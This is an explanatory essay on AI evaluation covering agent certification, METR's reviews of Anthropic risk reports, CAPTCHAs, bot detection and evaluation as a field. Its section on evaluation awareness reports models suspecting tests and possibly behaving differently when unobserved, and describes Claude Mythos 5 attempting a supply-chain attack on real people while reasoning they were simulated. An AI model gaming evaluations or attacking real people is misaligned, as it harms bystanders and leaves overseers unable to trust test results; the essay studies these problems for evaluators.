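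Copies of one agent in a market can also fail together. If 100 shops use the same agent and a new kind of message confuses it, all 100 may fail on the same day. Certificates for individual agents don't cover such risks. To cover them, an assessor would have to test groups of agents, even though nobody may know which agents will meet.

### When the agent suspects a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, undermines this assumption. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, explains that a system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release.

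Suppose an agent never fails when it suspects it is being tested, but makes one deliberate mistake in every 100 real cases. If it recognises every trial as a test, it will pass them all, whether there are 30,000 or 3 million. The assessor is measuring the failure rate in situations that look like tests, and more trials only make that estimate more precise.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

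A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that suspicion. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work, in which case the suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real use. To judge whether a test result is trustworthy, an assessor would want to know how often the model suspects a test in each situation, and whether it behaves differently when it does.

Models may also behave worse when they think a situation isn't real. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid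 justifications for this belief. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning indicates it thought it was in a simulation. This is sensible for certification too. If an assessor excused every failure in which the agent thought nobody was at risk, the agent could pass and then harm real people because it wrongly thought the same about them.

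An assessor can try to make tests harder to recognise, for example by using copies of real requests with personal details removed. Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to be able to inspect what happens inside a model. This would supplement black-box testing, which can't distinguish an agent that is reliable from one that is reliable only when it suspects a test.

Outside evaluators rarely have what they need for such work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion about METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the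 term.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how far an assessor can get without a measured failure rate. In the report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely in the models it had in July. To support this, it claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that any severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

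These claims differ in how long they would remain true. If a model is harmless because it lacks an ability, the next version may be dangerous. If it is harmless because of its training or safeguards, more capable models may be harmless too, as long as the training or safeguards still work on them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. A certificate based on their judgment would therefore need an early expiry date.

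The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, and a test that finds no problem is good evidence of safety only if it would have detected one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

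The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models for it. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions during its check. Under these terms, their criticism is more persuasive than praise would have been, but readers still depend on three people's judgement of evidence they can't see in full.

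METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report. It accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. An assessor can consistently believe a claim and reject the evidence offered for it if they have other reasons to believe it. A buyer told only that METR agreed with the conclusion would not learn that METR found the report's support for it inadequate.

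For a further review in November, Anthropic gave METR much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The better access led to a more specific disagreement, about whether the models had crossed that threshold.

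It also made the conclusions harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed that evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

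Compared with the shop's certificate, these reviews specify the models and a date but give no numerical threshold or confidence level, only "low" and METR's "best guess". The numbers are missing because nobody can run 30,000 independent trials of a catastrophe. An assessor has to weigh arguments about why one wouldn't happen instead.

### Certification schemes for agents

The schemes that existed or were under discussion in 2026 combine testing with paperwork in different proportions, and so do even the experts' assessments of models. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for a summary published in September, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. If the shop's assessor worked this way, the certificate would rest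 mostly on information from the seller.

AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, published it in 2025. Outside testers try to make the agent produce harmful content, invent facts, give in to attacks or misuse its tools. They repeat the tests at least every three months, and a certificate lasts a year. The company seeking certification must also provide documents, such as evidence that it has a plan for responding to failures and has made particular people responsible for the agent.

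This covers several things that the 3/n calculation leaves out, notably attacks and updates. But passing the tests doesn't by itself establish a failure rate. To work one out, a buyer would need to know how many trials the testers ran, how they chose them and how many the agent failed. A plan for responding to failures may limit the damage when the agent fails, but it isn't evidence of how often the agent will fail.

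The European Union's AI Act covers agents according to their use rather than as a separate category, so an agent that screens job applications counts as high-risk, while the shop's refund agent probably doesn't. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider does this itself by examining its documentation and quality management. Outside bodies are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

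The Act does require testing, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This comes close to the threshold on the shop's certificate. But the law sets no general failure rate or number of trials, and in a self-assessment no outsider has to repeat the tests. The law addresses updates by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, though which updates are substantial is open to argument. A certificate from an outside body can last for up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system, while an agent's underlying model may be obsolete within months.

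In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington proposed "autonomy certificates". They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from directing the work at the lowest level to only observing at the highest. A third party would examine the developer's written case and supporting evidence, then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate in a given environment. Tests could help by finding the least human involvement the agent needs to reach a required accuracy.

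This would allow the shop to let the agent propose refunds before there is enough evidence to let it pay them. By approving or rejecting each payment, an employee would also collect the trials needed for the next level. However, the failure rate at one level doesn't necessarily apply to another. With an employee checking, the shop observes how often the agent and the employee fail together, and the employee may become less attentive after approving a thousand correct refunds.

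NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in early 2026. Its initial aims included encouraging industry to develop shared standards and studying how to secure agents and establish their identity. Such standards could make certificates easier to write, for instance by helping assessors reliably identify which agent they tested, but assessors would still need a way to test how well the agent works.

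Governments have also started to write guidance for assessors. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses third-party evaluators and draws on the work of members including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Better methods would make assessors' results more comparable, but the guidance does not certify any agent, and an evaluator who follows it still has to choose the shop's threshold and task class.

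The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would have outside experts evaluate whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). These evaluations would cover whole companies, so an expert could find that a company's procedures are sound without learning how often one of its agents sends a refund to the wrong person.

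## How would a theory of evaluation help to detect bots?

People who run websites detect bots by inferring from behavior whether a person or a program is behind a visit, an account or a message. This is the reverse of certifying an agent, where the assessor knows which system it is and wants to know what it will do. CAPTCHAs, which Hernández-Orallo counted as evaluation by human discrimination, are one way to detect bots.

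In his notation, Ω contains two groups, people and programs, and the tester needs tasks on which their results differ. A task that both groups nearly always pass is useless for this purpose, however well it measures ability. Theory can help the tester work out how large the difference has to be, how many tasks to set, and how often the decision will be wrong.

### What a CAPTCHA assumes

In November 1999, the website Slashdot held an online vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) uses this story to explain why websites need a test that keeps programs out.

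They describe a CAPTCHA informally as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass but current computer programs can't. In simplified form, their formal definition has three conditions:

1. At least a given share of people pass the test with a probability above some level β.
2. The test rests on an AI problem that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard.
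3. Anyone with a program that passed more often than some lower level η could use it to solve that problem.

Yahoo's CAPTCHA at the time required visitors to type a distorted word. A program that often passed would be able to read distorted text, a long-standing goal of machine-vision researchers. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore called this "win-win", since either the test kept programs out or somebody solved a useful problem.

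Cryptographers argue in a similar way. They can sometimes prove that anyone who broke a code could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody has solved so far, though they can't prove that nobody will ever break the code. For CAPTCHAs, a stronger guarantee is impossible. Von Ahn and colleagues regard the human brain as a program that passes the test, so nobody can prove that no program will pass it.

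They also require the test's code to be public, so an attacker may know everything except the random choices behind a particular puzzle. A test that drew its questions from a secret book would not qualify, because someone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI. Hernández-Orallo advised evaluators to keep M and p secret, but a CAPTCHA must work even when the attacker knows both.

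If people do better than programs, a website can widen the gap by setting several puzzles. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program solves it 10% of the time. If the website sets three independent puzzles and admits anyone who solves at least two, it admits 97.2% of people and 2.8% of programs. If the program improves to 80%, the website needs about 130 puzzles to reject at most 5% of people and admit at most 5% of programs, which is more than most people would solve to open an email account. If the program reaches 90%, it does as well as people, and adding puzzles cannot separate them.

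A test can therefore stop being a CAPTCHA without anybody changing it. Von Ahn and colleagues expected this, and noted that many AI researchers thought all hard AI problems would eventually be solved. They saw two reasons not to worry. Websites could switch to another unsolved problem. And a test only has to stop the programs that exist when a visitor takes it, whereas an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades. But the replacement has to be a problem that people solve quickly, that programs can't solve, and that a computer can generate and grade. Fewer such problems are left as AI improves.

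### How agents do on CAPTCHAs

In May 2025, people were still far better than AI agents at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested both on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40%.

A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle. Other versions put the puzzles on cluttered web pages, made them harder, or accepted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and movements fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. Not every type of puzzle had every version. The table gives the average success rates of the three best agents and the weakest.

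| Agent | Basic puzzles | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Qwen-Max | 9% | 9% | 0% | 3% |

Distorted text no longer kept out the leading models. Four of the eight agents transcribed it correctly every time, and another did so 98% of the time. Among the basic puzzles, the agents had the most trouble with clicking icons in the right order, which even Claude Opus 4.6 did correctly only 56% of the time.

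Song and colleagues conclude that agents are not yet ready to stand in reliably for people on protected websites. That is reasonable from the view of someone who wants an agent to do a task for them, but websites need a stricter standard. An agent that passes 24% of the time has about a 75% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, so even the process check helps little unless the website limits attempts. A low score for agents is useful only if people do much better on the same puzzles. The 93.3% comes from a different set of puzzles, so it doesn't show how many people would pass the harder ones or the process check. The agents in the table are also no longer the strongest available.

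### Recent Turing tests

A website could instead have someone talk to the visitor, as in Turing's imitation game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some models received only brief instructions, and others also received a persona to adopt. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators could recognise a poor imitation.

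Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with another 205 people, replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

| AI system | Length of game | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
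| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Random guessing would mistake the AI system for the human half the time, and interrogators made this mistake more often than that with GPT-4.5 when it was given a persona. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each speaker with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

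People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at the task. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 69% of the time.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because Finnish is less common in training data and its colloquial form differs greatly from the written one. In 36 games, judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right.

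Segersven and Henttonen decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That rule is easier to pass in a small study. With 36 games, the results are compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time, which would be a clear failure for the model. Jones and Bergen's result for GPT-4.5 is much stronger evidence because the model did significantly better than chance in both groups.

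If judges can't tell people from machines, there may be no difference to find, or the judges may be missing it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. People and models answered questions about short stories involving, for example, irony or deception. Judges then saw a story with one human answer and one machine answer and had to say which was which. The judges included more than 3,800 people and the models themselves.

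Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' sensitivity on a scale where guessing scores 0. With GPT-5's answers, people scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and only 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5 scored 2.09 and 2.01 on the same tasks. A simple statistical program that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors picked correctly in 92.5% of pairs, so the answers differed in detectable ways that people mostly failed to use.

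The experiment used short written answers rather than live conversation, so it doesn't show that a program would have beaten Jones and Bergen's interrogators. But *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, found the same pattern in 72,191 tests, mostly of older models. In conversations, human judges recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, which amounts to 56.5% accuracy on an even mix. Simple programs trained as judges did better than people across the tasks.

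Websites would therefore do better to use programs as judges, and researchers have started to build tests for such judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a benchmark for language models that act as judges. Its AI speakers are ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama, so a judge that scores well on it could still fail to detect newer models.

### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly humans

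Suppose a social network has a detector that correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people. If 1% of 10,000 accounts are bots, there are 100 bots and 9,900 people. The detector flags 95 of the bots, but it also flags 5% of the people, or 495 accounts. Only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts, or 16%, are bots.

| | 1% of accounts are bots | 20% of accounts are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 95 of 100 | 1,900 of 2,000 |
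| People flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are bots | 16% | 83% |

This detector flags 95% of bots and 5% of people, so a flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 19. If the base rate, the share of bots in the population, is 1%, a flag raises those odds from 1:99 to 19:99, and the account is still probably human. For 90% of flagged accounts to be bots at that base rate, the detector could flag only about one person in 940 by mistake.

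A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it has the same accuracy and checks all 10,000 accounts, both detectors will flag about 90 bots and 25 people, so 78% of the accounts flagged by both will be bots. In practice, both detectors may make the same mistakes, such as flagging people who post unusually often, and then the second helps much less.

Base rates also matter to researchers who only want to know how many bots there are. At a base rate of 1%, the detector flags 5.9% of all accounts, so a researcher who counts flags overestimates the number of bots about sixfold. The researcher can correct for this if the error rates are known:

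share of bots = (share flagged − error rate on people) / (detection rate on bots − error rate on people)

Here that is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1%. But when bots are rare, a small mistake about the detector's error rate on people can double the estimate. If that rate is really 4% instead of 5%, the same number of flags means that 2.1% of accounts are bots.

### Detectors for social media

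*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) examined Botometer, a tool that social scientists widely used to score how likely a Twitter account was to be a bot. Studies that relied on it estimated that bots had posted 19% of the tweets about the 2016 American presidential election, and that 9.9% of German parties' followers were bots.

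Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months. Many of the accounts should have been easy to classify, since the people included members of the American and German parliaments and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots.

They first measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Botometer's AUROC was 0.85, below the 0.94 its makers had reported. It was 0.93 for telling American politicians from mostly English-language bots, but 0.76 for telling German politicians from German bots.

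Because the AUROC compares one bot with one person, it doesn't depend on what share of accounts are bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore added a measure that does. It is roughly the share of flagged accounts that are bots, averaged over different thresholds for flagging. In their data, 40% of the accounts were bots, and Botometer scored 0.77 on this measure. When they resampled the data so that only 15% were bots, the share they assumed for Twitter as a whole, the score fell to 0.50, although the AUROC stayed the same.

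Researchers who use such a score also have to choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite one study that used 0.43 and another that used 0.76. Botometer's makers had warned users against setting an arbitrary threshold. Even with a fixed threshold, an account's score could change enough from week to week to change its classification.

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined the data that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. On one of the most widely used data sets, the best neural network was essentially perfect. Hays and colleagues found two yes-or-no questions that each separated the bots from the people with 98% accuracy.

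One of these questions worked only because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". A detector can score very well on such data by learning how researchers collected the human accounts, and still be of little use for ordinary accounts.

Almost all the other data sets had similar shortcuts. Complex detectors that Hays and colleagues trained on one data set did badly on others, and training a detector on all but one did not make it work well on the one left out. At least 58 papers had used these data sets. Like the company's 200 sums, the tests did not match their task class, but here the whole field made the mistake.

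The labels are also uncertain. In most of the data sets, people had labeled the accounts by hand, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Some accounts are partly automated and fit neither label. Twitter had better information about its users than outsiders did, but it kept its methods secret. When Elon Musk was negotiating to buy the company, Twitter said that fewer than 5% of the users it counted were bots. Musk said there were many more, but outsiders could not check either claim.

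Detection has since become harder. In 2023, Twitter ended the free data access that outside detectors relied on. The same year, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. They found it because some accounts had posted the chatbot's refusals by mistake. Detectors of machine-written text could not reliably distinguish the accounts from people. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments in a debating forum on Reddit, and the moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. These cases show that bots can go unnoticed for months, but they are too few to estimate how many do.

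### How well can any detector do?

These failures might be the fault of particular detectors. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), proved a limit that applies to all detectors that judge a text by its content:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between machine text and human text. It is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. It ranges from 0, when people and the machine produce every text equally often, to 1, when no text could come from both.

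The limit follows from this definition because a detector flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Adding up the best possible results at every threshold gives the formula, which for TV = 0.2 limits the AUROC to at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

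Sadasivan and colleagues argued that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text would fall as language models learned to imitate people better, and that reliable detection would become impossible. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this distance grows when a detector has more text to work with. As long as the distributions of single human and AI texts differ at all, enough independent samples from the same source will reveal whether a person or a model wrote them.

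Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of people's posts, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2 for a single post. But a detector that checks 100 independent posts from each account, and flags accounts that use the phrase in more than half of them, catches about 97% of the machines and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of the people.

Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different situations. A social network that has years of posts from an account can use the second, while a teacher with one short essay is closer to the first. The second argument also requires the posts to be independent and come from one source, so it doesn't cover an account shared by a person and a program. If TV is exactly 0, more text doesn't help.

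The distance can also be estimated from experiments. Zhao and colleagues' statistical program picked out the machine's answer in 92.5% of pairs, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.925. By the formula, TV was therefore at least about 0.6 for GPT-5's answers to those stories. Machine text was still easy for the program to detect in that setting, even though people found it hard. The same program picked correctly in 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4, so the distance was probably shrinking.

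### When machines can do whatever people can

A CAPTCHA needs a task that people do better than machines. If machines can do everything people can do through a screen and keyboard, no such task exists, and harder puzzles only exclude more people. Tasks that machines do too well, such as multiplying large numbers instantly, only expose machines that don't pretend to fail. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study were often right when they chose a speaker as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge, but a machine can fake that too. Once a machine can match people's mistakes as well as their successes, TV is 0 for every task, and no black-box test of ability can separate the two.

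Websites can still use evidence other than ability. Many already check how a visitor moves the mouse, how quickly requests arrive, and whether the device or network address has been involved in abuse. Since 2018, Google's reCAPTCHA has offered a version that gives the website a score without showing most visitors a puzzle.

Behavioural signals are convenient, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that checking how an answer is produced stops many agents that know the right answer. But websites must monitor every visitor to use these signals, and the great majority of visitors are human. People who navigate by keyboard or screen reader, or who hide their network address for privacy, can look unusual and get blocked. Programs can also learn to imitate the signals, and the base-rate problem applies to a behavioural score as it does to any other detector.

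A second approach is to have honest bots identify themselves. A bot's operator publishes a cryptographic key, and the bot signs each request with a matching secret key. The website can then verify who operates the bot and decide whether to admit it. This helps because many websites welcome some bots, such as search engine crawlers or a customer's shopping agent, and mainly want someone to hold responsible if a bot misbehaves.

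OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on the method the same year. A valid signature identifies a bot, but because signing is voluntary, a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is human. The European Union's AI Act has a similar limit. It requires providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious, but it can't make a fraudster comply. If websites admit only signed bots from well-known companies, small operators, archivists and researchers may lose access, and the companies that keep the lists of trusted bots will gain power over the web.

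The third approach is to certify people instead of bots. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let people show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a person and hasn't already received a credential. The holder can prove to a website that the credential is valid without disclosing which one it is. Each person has only one pseudonym per website, so a website can stop them from opening a thousand accounts. The pseudonym is different on every website, so two websites can't link their records of the same person.

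These credentials limit how many accounts an operator can run on one website, because a thousand accounts require a thousand people's credentials. They don't detect bots, since someone can still let a program use their credential, or sell it. The limit would still have made Slashdot's vote fair, provided that few people sold theirs.

By late 2026, no personhood credential had become a general requirement for using the web. The best-known scheme, World, issues a digital identity to people who let a device photograph their irises. Authorities in Spain, Portugal, Kenya and Hong Kong have each ordered it to stop collecting such data. European Union countries have until the end of December 2026 to offer their residents a digital identity wallet. The wallet could let people prove facts about themselves online without giving their names, but its purpose is general identification rather than keeping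 bots out.

Issuers of personhood credentials would also make mistakes, and someone would have to measure these. An assessor could estimate how often one person obtains two credentials, and how often the issuer turns away a real person who lacks documents or whose biometric scan fails. In a country with 50 million adults, wrongly rejecting 1% of them would exclude 500,000 people from every website that required a credential.

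## Has evaluation become a discipline, and who controls it?

When Hernández-Orallo gave his lecture in 2014, no government had an institute for testing AI models, and no leading machine learning conference had a track for benchmark papers. By late 2026, there were several such institutes and one very large track, and the heads of the biggest AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

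This activity alone does not make evaluation a discipline. A discipline has shared theory and methods, places to publish, a way to train newcomers, and lasting jobs and funding. Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies whose systems they judge.

### Theory and methods

Evaluators can draw on plenty of theory, from item response theory to the statistics of rare failures, but different groups use different parts of it. Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers on evaluation, mostly from the previous five years, and recorded the goals, methods and research culture behind each. They identified six approaches, which they call paradigms.

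| Paradigm | What evaluators mainly want to know | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system performs best | Give every system the same tasks and compare averages |
| Evals | Whether a system could do something dangerous | Try to provoke its worst behaviour, for example by red teaming |
| Construct-oriented | Which abilities explain a system's results | Design tests of particular abilities, often with ideas from psychology |
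| Exploratory | What a system does and how it fails | Try many kinds of input and describe the results |
| Real-world impact | What a system does to the people who use it | Study users, for example at work |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Whether a system meets its specification | Apply engineering tests and sometimes formal proofs |

Burden and colleagues report that these groups often work in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's results. Even within the European Union's AI Act, "evaluation" means measuring a model's capabilities in one article and identifying its risks in another.

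The differences can cause misunderstandings. Suppose a benchmark maker finds that a model answers 99% of medical questions safely, and a red team finds a prompt that makes it recommend a lethal dose. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark measures average behavior and the red team looks for the worst case. But a hospital that hears only "the model passed its evaluation" won't know which kind of evaluation it passed.

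Burden and colleagues describe the six paradigms as their own attempt to map the field. They plot the papers using the same annotations they used to describe the paradigms, so the clustering of papers by paradigm is only weak evidence that the paradigms are separate. Counting how often each group cites the others would test their isolation more directly. They also left out purely theoretical papers, so we can't tell from their survey how much theory the field has. Even if the paradigms are separate, evaluation could still be a discipline, since chemistry has separate branches too, although chemists share units and a periodic table.

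*Evaluation Cards* contains better evidence on whether evaluators have common methods. It reviews 52 papers from 2020 to 2025, selected from 748 candidates, that recommend how to evaluate AI or report the results. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, which the paper arranges by stage of work: designing the test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it and publishing the results. The reviewers classified the recommendations very consistently, so the list is a reliable summary, but the 52 papers may still disagree with each other.

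Evaluators mostly don't report what such advice asks for. The team also examined about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. When developers and outsiders had published matching results, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

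For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold about half the time. Part of the problem is that names omit details. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by one testing firm.

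One missing setting is enough to count against a result, and some of the missing details may be in documents that the team's database doesn't cover. But outsiders who ran the same kinds of test reported more than the developers did, so at least some of the omissions were avoidable. Evaluators have written a great deal of advice about good methods, but few can yet rely on their colleagues to follow it.

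### Conferences and training

Low prestige seemed to best explain the long neglect of evaluation, and a conference that began to welcome evaluation papers would test that explanation. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, comes close to providing such a test. In 2021 it opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, with reviewers who would judge them by standards suited to such work. These papers first appeared in separate proceedings, but from 2022 they appeared alongside the conference's other papers. By 2025 the organisers also required researchers to put new datasets online with a description in a standard machine-readable format.

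Submissions to the track roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, from fewer than 500 to nearly 2,000. Submissions to the main track also grew, from about 9,000 to about 21,600, but that is an increase of less than two and a half times. Researchers therefore took up this kind of work faster than the conference as a whole grew, as the prestige explanation predicts. But language models became popular in the same years and gave everyone more to test, which may also explain some of the difference.

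The track also mainly attracts new tests rather than studies of what tests measure. Peer review doesn't ensure that makers define what their tests measure, since the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues criticised for vague constructs came from leading conferences.

Training for evaluators is less developed. Burden and colleagues note that people now come to AI evaluation from fields including psychology, economics, the social sciences and safety engineering. They bring useful methods but have no common education, which may be one reason for the conflicting terms. Practical training is available through short courses such as ARENA, a London programme that prepares engineers for AI safety work in a few weeks and teaches them to build evaluations of language models. But no degree in AI evaluation has become a standard way into the work, as doctorates in psychometrics have for people who design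 school examinations.

### Jobs and money

People can now make a living evaluating AI. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test companies' models, sometimes before release, and study how far such tests can be trusted. They also maintain Inspect, a free program that many other evaluators use to run tests.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It is AI companies' main government contact for testing, and it focuses on national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

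NIST has also tried broader methods. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot that included field testing, in which people used an AI application much as they would in ordinary life. The testers filled in questionnaires, and annotators labelled their conversations with the application. The evaluators then used "measurement trees" to show how these many small measurements combine into one judgement of whether the application is valid. The pilot is closer to what Weidinger and colleagues wanted than another benchmark would be, because it includes the people who use the system.

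Outside government, METR and Apollo Research test models and review companies' claims about them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works to make it possible to audit the most advanced AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as an unusually practical think tank that isn't exactly trying to be the auditor itself, although it planned some pilot audits.

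The jobs exist, but many depend on a few funders. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined, a charity that makes software for testing AI without exposing confidential data, is unusually open about this. It thanks Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, for supporting its evaluation work over several years. It also thanks Twitter and three large AI developers, Google, Microsoft and Meta, for early funding.

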